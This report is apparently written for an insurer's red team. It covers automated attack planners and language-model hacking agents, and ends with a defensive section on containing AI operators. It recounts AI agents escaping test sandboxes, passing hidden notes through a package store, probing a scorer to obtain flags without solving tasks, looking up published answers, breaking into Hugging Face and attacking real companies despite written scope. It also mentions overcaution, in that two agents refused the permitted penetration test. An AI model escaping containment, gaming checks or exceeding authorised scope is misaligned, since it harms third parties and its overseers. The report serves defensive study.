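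The red team can remove from the planner's list any action that the imitated attacker does not use. This sometimes leaves no complete path, because public reports omit steps. A looser method is to reward the planner more for using the attacker's known techniques and let it fill the gaps with others.

### Bounty Hunter

Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025) present *Bounty Hunter*, a planner for Caldera that lets the user adjust the imitated attacker's behaviour. Caldera's Look Ahead Planner already scored each action partly by what it might lead to. Bounty Hunter also imitates the break-in, lets the user set how conspicuous the attacker should be, and adds controlled randomness.

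The user names a goal, which gets 1,000 points by default, while every other action gets 1. The planner then works backwards, scoring each action by adding its own reward to the rewards of the actions that follow, which are multiplied by 0.4 for each step of delay. Suppose the goal is to send out a folder of sensitive files, and the software must first find the folder and then compress it. Compressing scores 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401, and finding scores 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.16 × 1,000, or about 161. The planner finds the folder first because the other two actions can't run yet, then uses the scores to move towards the goal.

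Bounty Hunter lets the user adjust how conspicuous the attacker is by multiplying an action's score by *dʷ*, where *d* measures how easy the action is to detect and *w* is the user's setting. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues compared two ways of collecting the same information about a network, a well-known attack script and tools already on the machine. They based *d* on the log entries and alerts that each produced in a test environment, which gave 2 for the script and 1.27 for the built-in tools. With *w* at 1, the script scored 802 and the built-in tools 509, so the planner ran the script. With *w* at −1, the scores were 200.5 and 316, so it used the built-in tools. The setting affects which of the supplied actions the planner chooses, but does not make any action stealthier.

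In the main experiment, Bounty Hunter had to take control of a Windows network of two workstations and a server. It had more than 1,700 actions to choose from and started with only the range of network addresses to search. When a search for stored passwords found nothing, it obtained a password another way and reached its goal. The attack took about 12.5 minutes on an ordinary laptop. Most of that time was spent running commands or waiting for Caldera's agents to check in.

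The planner can also choose actions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. Over 1,000 runs with the default goal reward, it produced 999 different sequences, with an average of 15.6 actions and a maximum of 57. With the goal worth 10,000 points, it produced 628 different sequences, with an average of 5.2 actions. In the insurer's retest, this variation would make it harder for analysts to recognise last year's attack. A red team can fix the random seed to repeat a sequence exactly, for example to compare two detection tools.

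These results came from a deliberately weak network with the antivirus switched off. Common antivirus products block Caldera's standard agents, so a company has to disable the products, make exceptions for the agents or supply different agents. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues consider this acceptable, partly because users in an earlier survey did not rank getting past defences among the features they most wanted. This is acceptable in the insurer's isolated copy, but on the live machines it would conflict with the insurer's decision to keep every scanner running.

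### From threat reports to attack plans

Bounty Hunter still needs people to supply actions with correct preconditions and effects. AURORA, Wang and colleagues' system, uses a language model for much of that work. The model reads the documentation of existing attack tools and describes each action by choosing from a fixed vocabulary of conditions, such as "has administrator access". If nothing in the vocabulary fits, AURORA leaves the action out. The process produced 5,555 usable actions from five tools.

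The fixed vocabulary is a sensible precaution against invented answers, though some errors remain. In a sample of 150 actions, the model's preconditions matched human experts' for 93% of the actions, and its effects matched for 86%. The model made mistakes on 58% of the actions when it was given only the full vocabulary, without the step-by-step guidance.

AURORA then reads a report on a real attacker and extracts the techniques. A conventional planner, not the language model, assembles the attack in up to 12 stages, with extra reward for actions that resemble those in the report. In a test on 50 reports, this reward raised the average number of matching techniques from 13 to 17. The gain is worthwhile, but the imitation is partial because the planner uses other techniques when the attacker's don't fit.

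Wang and colleagues generated attacks from 250 reports and ran three research detectors against them. The best one detected about 48% of the attack activity, and all three did much worse than in earlier studies. The attacks' longer chains of steps probably explain some of the decline. The detectors were also trained on only five hours of simulated normal activity, which is very little.

AURORA avoids the problem of incomplete knowledge by assuming that the user can describe the target network, including its software and known weaknesses. That assumption suits a laboratory or the insurer's isolated copy. But the resulting plan would poorly imitate an intruder who has to discover the network, because it would leave out the mistakes such an intruder makes, which often alert defenders.

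*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that gives the language model more to do. The model reads a report and lists the attacker's goals. It then uses the list and a description of the target network to write a command for each step, and records which steps depend on which others. The software turns the result into Caldera abilities and runs them. If a command fails, the software sorts the error into one of four types, such as faulty syntax or a missing file, and asks the model for a correction, up to three times.

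In the main test, attack plans based on 11 detailed reports from South Korea's internet security agency were run on a network of up to three Windows machines. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the four models overall, plans averaged 27 steps. 69.6% of the steps ran successfully at first, and 84.2% did after corrections. Writing and correcting a plan took a little over three minutes and cost $0.35. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

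Despite those success rates, the plans were only partly faithful to the reports. On average, 74% of the techniques in a plan also appeared in the report, but the plan included only 52% of the report's techniques. In one case, the plan included 19 of the report's techniques, left out 35 and added 2 others. Some of the missing techniques were contained in other steps, but others, including a search for passwords in files, were absent altogether. Neither percentage accounts for the order of the steps.

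Choi and colleagues also compared their system with AURORA on ten reports from AURORA's own collection.

| Average over ten reports | AURORA | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a plan | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| Steps that ran before corrections | 60.7% | 32.9% |
| Steps that ran in the end | 60.7% | 65.2% |
| Plan's techniques that were in the report | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| Report's techniques that were in the plan | 23.9% | 34.7% |

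The newer system has a slight advantage over AURORA in completed steps, doing better on five reports, worse on four and equally well on one. Its first attempts were much worse than AURORA's because its language model wrote every command from scratch, while AURORA drew on commands from established tools. AURORA can replace a failed action with another from its library, but it doesn't rewrite the command.

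A step can also run without working as an attack. The language model's instructions allow it to substitute a stand-in, such as a command that only prints text, when the real command is impossible. Such a step would presumably count as a success, although defenders would have nothing to detect. A red team should therefore check what each step did before using its result to judge the defenders.

Automatic correction causes another problem in a test of defences. The system treats "access denied" as an error to fix and may retry with higher privileges or a different tool, but the message often means a defence has worked. The insurer's red team should record the refusal as a result and let the control group decide whether to grant a leg-up. Otherwise the software will work round the control being tested without reporting it.

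Choi and colleagues call their system fully automated, but a person still has to build the test network and write its description. The system produces a plan in a few minutes, which they compare with MITRE's record of publishing 14 scenarios in six years, or about one every five months. MITRE's specialists did not necessarily spend five months writing each one, but the system probably still saves a lot of time, at least on a first draft that an expert then checks.

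### Plug-ins for attacks on machine learning

Nearly all the actions in these systems concern ordinary computers, but Caldera's first plug-in for ATLAS techniques, Arsenal, came out in March 2023. MITRE and Microsoft built it on Counterfit, Microsoft's library of attacks on machine learning algorithms, so that security staff could run those attacks without knowing much about machine learning (MITRE, 2023). It began with only a few adversary profiles. Counterfit's attacks are meant to make a model give wrong answers, so Arsenal would be more useful for testing the insurer's classifier than for imitating a malicious file in the insurer's registry.

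Cunningham and Dotter reported that MITRE's project had written its first scenarios as Ansible playbooks, which are scripts for setting up and running software on many machines, and that users could choose which language model to attack. As of May 2026, the project planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera through new plug-ins.

Until suitable plug-ins appear, the insurer's red team has to write its own abilities for requesting a model, loading it and checking whether the registry accepted it. The commands are short, but the preconditions need more care because the planner must treat a model blocked by the import check as unavailable to load.

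## What language-model agents can do as attackers in tests

Caldera's planners can use only the actions that somebody has described for them, whereas a language-model agent can write a new command or repair a broken tool when its existing tools and commands aren't enough. By December 2026, the best of these agents could take over a well-protected practice network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, its hardest test, in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

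Zero Energy is a cyber range, a network built for practising attacks and defence. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with SpecterOps and applied many recommended defences. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, but needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models cost $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper because it was faster.

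AISI's earlier ranges had a built-in weak path for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy had none, so the models had to find weaknesses its builders had left by accident. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a company using the public versions should not expect the same performance.

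### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a program that gives the model a goal, runs the commands the model writes, shows it the output and asks for the next step. This loop is enough for short tasks, but an attack that lasts many hours needs more structure. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) built and tested ARTEMIS, an agent with the usual parts of such a structure.

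| Part | What it does in ARTEMIS |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | A model that decides what to investigate and hands out the work |
| Sub-agents | Models that each carry out one task, with instructions written for that task |
| Tools | Ordinary security programs, a command line and web search |
| Memory | A task list, notes and summaries of earlier work |
| Checker | A module that tests whether a finding is in scope, new and repeatable |

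An agent needs memory because its model can take in only so much text at once. When the supervisor decides it has finished, ARTEMIS summarises the work so far, clears the old text and starts a new session from the summary. This let it work for 16 hours. On the same job, OpenAI's coding agent Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent, an agent from earlier security research, stopped in just under two hours.

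Language-model agents differ from traditional planning tools mainly in who supplies the actions. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on attack paths for large defence exercises, notes that the agents can search for arbitrary weaknesses to exploit, while the planning tools need a list of actions that people have prepared. An advantage of the list is that a control group can read it before the exercise and know everything the software might do, which is not possible with an agent because its actions are open-ended.

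An agent also has to interpret the output of the commands it runs. Caldera has parsers for this, but an agent relies on its language model. If the model misreads the output, the mistake goes into the notes and later steps build on it. The checker exists partly to catch such mistakes.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Lin and colleagues compared ARTEMIS with ten security professionals on a real network of about 8,000 machines in a large research university's computer science department. Each professional received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours. The agents started from the same kind of machine as the professionals, and the researchers scored only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work.

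Each valid finding earned points for severity and complexity:

score = *W* + *D* + *E*, if the tester exploited the weakness

score = *W* + *D* − 0.2*E*, if the tester only confirmed that it was there

Here *W* is 8 for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informative finding. *D* measures how hard the weakness is to detect and *E* how hard it is to exploit. ARTEMIS exploited a critical weakness in a shared folder, with *D* and *E* both at 4, and earned 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 points. It also confirmed a critical weakness in the department's name servers, with *D* at 2 and *E* at 8, but did not exploit it, so it earned 8 + 2 − 1.6 = 8.4 points. A working exploit would have earned 18.

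| Tester | Submissions | Valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
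| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models made nine valid findings and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The scoring formula favours difficult exploits, whereas an ordinary penetration test prioritises easy ones because attackers will probably try those first. But ARTEMIS would still have come second on severity points alone.

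How the agent was built made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside Codex and none inside CyAgent. Three other agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and the third, Incalmo, stalled during its first look at the network. Incalmo is an earlier system of cooperating agents that follow a rigid graph of tasks. It accepted only a list of targets, not the fuller instructions the others received, so the comparison was a little unfair to it.

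ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals, eight of whom submitted nothing invalid. In one case, the server returned a code that normally means success, so ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. Such an error could distort the score of a red team exercise. If the insurer's operator wrongly believed it had read the false password, the report might record a missed detection when there had been nothing to detect.

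ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows computer through an open remote-access page, but ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the page and moved on. Its reliance on text was sometimes useful. The professionals gave up on an old server's management page that modern browsers would not load, but both versions of ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and found a critical weakness.

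Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, which suggests that it could carry out the attacks but had not recognised the opportunities. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well have less trouble using graphical interfaces.

The comparison has some limits. Real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, which would give people more time to follow up what they found. The researchers built ARTEMIS themselves, and an appendix says they designed a second version after studying one of the professionals at work on this network, so the agent may have benefited from that person's example. Most importantly for a red team, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows how well ARTEMIS found weaknesses,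 but gives no evidence that it could avoid detection.

### What the university did to stay safe

The safeguards would suit many exercises on live systems. Every tester had a written list of networks in scope and was forbidden to take destructive actions. Each agent had a human observer who watched it work and could stop it at any time. The university's IT department had trained these observers, who were computer science students with experience in networking and security. A member of the department also watched the network's logs for signs of trouble.

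The observers could stop an agent in three independent ways: by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. The last two would still work if the agent's software stopped responding. The observers never had to stop an agent for unsafe or out-of-scope behaviour. The university fixed all the weaknesses before the researchers published.

The study's best-known figure, that ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour compared with $60 for a professional, leaves out the cost of this supervision. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours at these rates, each valid finding cost about $30 for the cheaper version, $66 for the better one and $87 for the average professional, who made 6.9 valid findings. Paying the observer even $30 an hour would raise the cost per finding to about $80 for the cheaper version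 and $99 for the better one.

### The AI Security Institute's earlier ranges

ARTEMIS was tested on a real university network, which can't be reset to repeat the same test later. AISI's ranges are artificial, and their results are easier to compare over time. The best known, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports early results. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8.

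Within weeks, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten, according to The Decoder. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 finished all 32 in three of ten. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes could be chance, but the rise from under ten steps to all 32 is too large for that.

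AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, but it estimated 14 hours in its earlier paper. The figure is therefore a rough guide to difficulty, too imprecise for calculating how many times faster a model is than a person.

In the earlier paper, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI found no point at which extra tokens stopped helping. A red team whose agent fails on a small budget therefore learns little about how its network would fare against an attacker with a larger one.

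These abilities also spread beyond the companies that develop them first. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight Chinese model from October roughly matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger security, although neither completed the hardest. Open weights help attackers, since anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. They also help a company like the insurer, which could run its operator on its own machines without sending an outside provider a detailed record of its weaknesses.

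The ranges leave out much of what an exercise is meant to test. AISI stated in July 2026 that the ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalize attackers for setting off alerts. The attacks also began after the intruder had gained access, so they did not test delivery. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, but the number of runs in which a model solves it does not measure whether an analyst would have noticed the attack.

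### When somebody is defending

A few tests in 2026 did include opposition. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker on practice networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker had an hour to collect flags, marked files that prove it reached a particular machine. The table gives the results with Opus 4.6 also acting as the defender.

| Defence | Flags taken on the small network, of 6 | Flags taken on the large network, of 30 |
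|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
| A defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender with control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

A single defender on one machine made little difference, because the attacker used a neighbouring machine with the same weakness. The attacker's success rate was between 60% and 70%, which doesn't fit the claim in the paper's summary that defenders cut it to between 0% and 55%.

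The zeros are less impressive than they look because, on the large network, the defenders blocked incoming connections so completely that every server became unreachable. Any company could stop an intruder this way, but it would also shut down its own business. The insurer's control group ended its first exercise to prevent a milder version of the same response. A test of defenders should therefore also check whether the company's services still work.

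The attacker did better on a more realistic company network from a commercial training provider. An Opus 4.6 defender with a 30-minute head start cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attack by a factor of three. When a smaller model defended the network, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. A security company that sells the smaller model helped write the study, though this result is unfavourable to its product.

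*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a range that is harder for agents, with eight company-like networks containing 156 machines. Some of the networks include antivirus software, decoy machines and a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The best of six agents, GPT-5.5 in Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks that followed a break-in, or 46.3% with detailed hints. The agents sometimes got past the defences on a machine, but they also walked into decoys and left warning signs, and their results varied widely between runs.

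This fits the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NCSC considered attacks by current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. But both judgements predate the models that solved Zero Energy, and this field changes a lot in nine months. A model that can work out an unplanned route through a hardened network might also work out which actions attract attention. There is no comparable published result yet for these newer models against people trying to catch them.

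### A capable attacker and a faithful one

All these tests score an agent on gaining access, finding weaknesses or completing steps. That is the right measure for a government that wants to know how dangerous a model could be. Adversary emulation also requires the agent to match a particular group's techniques, pace and typical mistakes, which none of the studies above scored.

A capable agent, like a planner that picks the highest-scoring path, may take a route that the imitated group would not use. The agent is harder to restrict to the group's route than the planner is, because it can find routes that nobody listed.

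Pace can change the result even if the agent uses the right techniques. Suppose the group spreads 30 actions that cause medium-priority alerts over 15 working days, and the insurer gets 40 other such alerts a day. On any day, two of 42 alerts come from the attack, or about 5%. An agent that performs the same 30 actions in five hours causes 30 of that day's 70 alerts, or 43%, which is much easier to notice. But a fast attack also gives the defenders less time to react. In the first exercise, the insurer's analyst opened the alerts two days after the file loaded, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took five hours and 18 minutes. An exercise run at the agent's pace could therefore make the defenders look better or worse than they would against the real group, and it would be hard to tell which.

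Defenders often catch intruders by noticing their mistakes. In Lin and colleagues' study, the professionals tended to forget things. One noted a promising server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate such leads. However, ARTEMIS misread login pages and moved on too soon. Analysts who practise only against agents may therefore learn to recognise the mistakes agents make but miss the ones people make.

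When the imitated attacker also uses an agent, an AI operator is probably more realistic than a person typing commands. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers have used agent software originally designed for red teams against organisations in several sectors. The NCSC said that ARTEX was attracting the most attention of these agents. ARTEX was also behind the fake Llama model on which the insurer based its scenario.

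The red team still has to choose how capable the simulated attacker should be. According to the NCSC, these attacks exploit familiar weaknesses with ordinary tools, and many criminals run cheap open models. An operator built on the strongest model available, with its safeguards off, would imitate an attacker the insurer is less likely to meet. Testing against it could still be worthwhile as a forecast of what criminals might do next year, provided the red team describes it that way in its report.

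A red team can make an agent imitate an attacker more faithfully by giving it the attacker's techniques, a timetable with realistic pauses and a rule against taking other routes. The team should then check the techniques in the agent's log against reports on the attacker, as Choi and colleagues did with their generated plans, and compare the time between actions. Tighter restrictions make the agent more like a planner, and for a short scenario with six known steps, a script may work just as well.

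### Choosing an operator

Cost is the usual argument for AI operators. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026) notes that companies rarely run tests from an assumed compromise because human testers are expensive, and that small companies and charities often can't afford them at all. The median run through Zero Energy cost $168 in model usage, which is no longer much of an obstacle. Paying a person $60 an hour to watch all 15.4 hours would cost $924, more than five times as much. A company pays the same for the control group's time, the legal work and the clean-up whoever runs the attack. An agent therefore saves the most on the second and later runs in an isolated copy, where a company can reasonably supervise it less closely than on live machines.

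The evidence on coverage also favours agents. The ten professionals at the university found 49 different weaknesses between them, but none found more than 13, and most weaknesses appeared in only one or two people's reports. A company that hires one tester for ten hours will therefore miss a lot. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once and followed leads that people dropped. AISI also used several models to search a copy of its own research platform for configuration errors over two weeks, and they found several real ones, including a previously unknown flaw.

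Liu and colleagues found that the same agent's results varied across repeated runs, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of what the agent can do. Technical faults add to the variation. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, eight of ten runs with one model on a public training network ended early because connections dropped or tools froze. In another run, the agent looked up published solutions to the exercise, and the researchers disallowed five of its 19 flags. A red team should run an agent several times, report every run and block its access to the answers.

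The model can also change between exercises. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name but solved The Last Ones at different rates, though the difference may have been luck. If the insurer's defenders do worse next year against an updated model, the model may have improved while the defenders stayed the same. With an open-weight model, the insurer can avoid this problem by keeping the exact file. With a commercial model, the insurer can run the old and new versions against the isolated copy before the retest to see how much they differ.

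Human testers have advantages that the scores only partly capture. A person got the highest score at the university, and the strongest professionals were more likely than ARTEMIS to use one weakness to get further in. People can usually explain in the debrief why they chose a route, but an agent's explanation may not match what caused its action. People are also easier to hold to a written agreement. In July 2026 AISI found that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test.

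The insurer can sensibly split the work between an agent and a human red team according to what each kind of operator has done well. An agent can search the isolated copy for routes to the registry that nobody has thought of, and run dozens of variations of the known attack to test the detection rules. A human red team should run the covert exercise on live machines, where the techniques and timing have to match the imitated attacker and an unexpected action could affect customers. The red team can add any new route the agent finds to the next scenario once somebody has repeated it by hand.

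## Keeping an AI operator within its limits

The insurer plans to let an agent search only the isolated copy of its pipeline, so the plan's safety depends on that isolation. OpenAI also relied on isolation when it tested its models' hacking skills. In July 2026, some of its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack anything outside the test.

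### The July 2026 break-in

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended the agents to work separately. It left out the safeguards of its public products to measure what the models could do without them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. In its technical report, OpenAI says it had trained the research model to be highly persistent.

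The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal package store that did. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the store and made it send requests to the internet for them. They also left notes for one another in the store, first in files and later in folder names.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes in the package store and reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team saw some of this late in the month |
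| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator control of the store, then overloaded it | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June |
| 5 to 7 July | Lost their message board | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its security tests |
| 8 to 10 July | Reached the internet again, started a new board and found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
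| 13 to 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and an alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation |
| 20 to 21 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the tests down | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

OpenAI missed several early warnings. The staff who answered the alert on 27 June traced it to agents using the package store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. A week later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Like the insurer's analysts, they had alerts but lacked the information to interpret them.

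The agents entered Hugging Face through the pipeline that processes uploaded datasets. They uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose their credentials and later run the agents' commands. The insurer's test file imitates the same kind of weakness. Less than 13 hours after running code on a single server, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for cloud services and for Hugging Face's private network and internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean. It was still checking for effects on customers when it wrote the disclosure. OpenAI later reported that the agents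 had also downloaded private evaluation data from a user's account. OpenAI's own customer data was unaffected.

In one step inside OpenAI, the agents carried out a supply chain attack by replacing a trusted container image in the package store with one of their own. Any test system that fetched the image afterwards would have run their code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any system did.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

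Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security logs, and several of the signals it flagged, taken together, revealed the intrusion. The company then used analysis agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents took hours instead of the usual days to build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial providers' models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The insurer's defenders should choose and test such a model before they need it.

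They should also expect to check its work. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's filters turned off, to read the agents' transcripts. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

### Two explanations

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to a combination of causes. The agents looked for ways to cheat on their tasks, persisted when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also cites not having extended its public products' safeguards to all its internal evaluations.

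METR's three investigators, one of whom was from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI's and METR's accounts largely agree on what happened but differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI stresses the search for solutions, and early coverage such as Fortune (2026) described an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR concluded that most agents were trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the main goal was to understand the scorer for about 60% and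 to find solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30%.

If METR is right, removing every answer from the internet would not have prevented the attack, because the agents would still have had a reason to investigate the scorer. OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents were trying to bypass, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

METR's evidence is limited because OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. To interpret the attack, METR also relied heavily on a model that had taken part in it. But the question most relevant to a red team is whether the agents simply misunderstood their limits, and the transcripts provide strong evidence that many did not. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few agents refused to take part,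 but over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for some time joined in.

### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

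In one case, the invented target company shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, whose credentials Claude then used. Claude had noted in its written reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026.

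The models responded differently when they recognised that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. A newer research model stopped on its own, but only after scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into one. That is encouraging, but three unplanned incidents can't show that newer models are reliably safer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger review found four cases, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

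Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for similar escapes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke out of the company's sandbox to reach off-limits outside systems. Models did exploit various sandbox misconfigurations, but none of these exploits compromised anything outside.

### Why a written scope is not enough

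A human tester who signs the rules of engagement can ask what an unclear line means, and may lose a job or face prosecution for ignoring it. An AI agent can be given the same rules, but it has no job or liberty to lose. It may also apply them while mistaken about its situation, as Claude did. A person who had to find an email provider, open an account and upload a package to a public repository would probably have realised that the exercise had gone outside its limits.

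Agents also tend to keep going when they should stop. A human tester who can't get past the import check tells the control group and asks for a leg-up. The ExploitGym agents had no comparable option when a task was impossible, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

The target can manipulate an agent too. The insurer's operator would read files, web pages and error messages on the machines it attacks, and any of this text could contain instructions written for an AI agent. A June 2026 audit of 12 open-source attack agents found that 10 allowed a compromise of the operator's own machine. That machine may hold the red team's logins and a list of the client's weaknesses. The audit's principle is to treat the model as untrusted, which means designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model might issue any command.

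Speed makes each of these problems worse. On 11 July, 26 minutes after Hugging Face's credentials were first disclosed, they appeared on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them.

Written limits are still useful. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public products could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But if that reduction had applied to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still have taken part. That could have been enough, since a single agent found the Hugging Face logins and devised the first successful attack.

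### Controls outside the model

The network should make it impossible for the operator to reach anything outside the exercise, whatever commands it issues. OpenAI had blocked direct connections but left a shared service that could make them on an agent's behalf. The insurer should list every service the operator can use and check what each can reach. It can copy the necessary software into the isolated pipeline beforehand and then remove the connection to the package store. A second firewall, managed by different staff, protects against a mistake in the first. Before each run, somebody should try to reach an outside address from the operator's machine. Anthropic and its partner each had a false belief about a connection, which one such test would have exposed.

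If the operator uses a commercial model, the program that calls it has to connect to the provider. That program can run on a separate machine, which passes only the model's commands into the isolated copy and only their output back. Running an open-weight model on the insurer's own machines avoids the outside connection.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a login can be misused if an agent strays or passes it on. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the package store. The insurer should instead create a separate login for each run, restrict it to the systems in scope and make it expire after a couple of hours. This safeguard fails if the operator can reach the system that issues the logins. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to create new administrator logins for themselves. The issuing system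 therefore belongs outside the exercise network, and the clean-up has to remove anything the last operator stored.

Some steps need a person's approval because nobody can reverse them. Anthropic could not recall its model's package from the 15 systems that had already run it. At the insurer, the list of such steps might include changing a registry entry, deleting anything, using a login the operator has found, and sending data out of the isolated copy. The list should be short, or the person approving will soon stop reading the requests.

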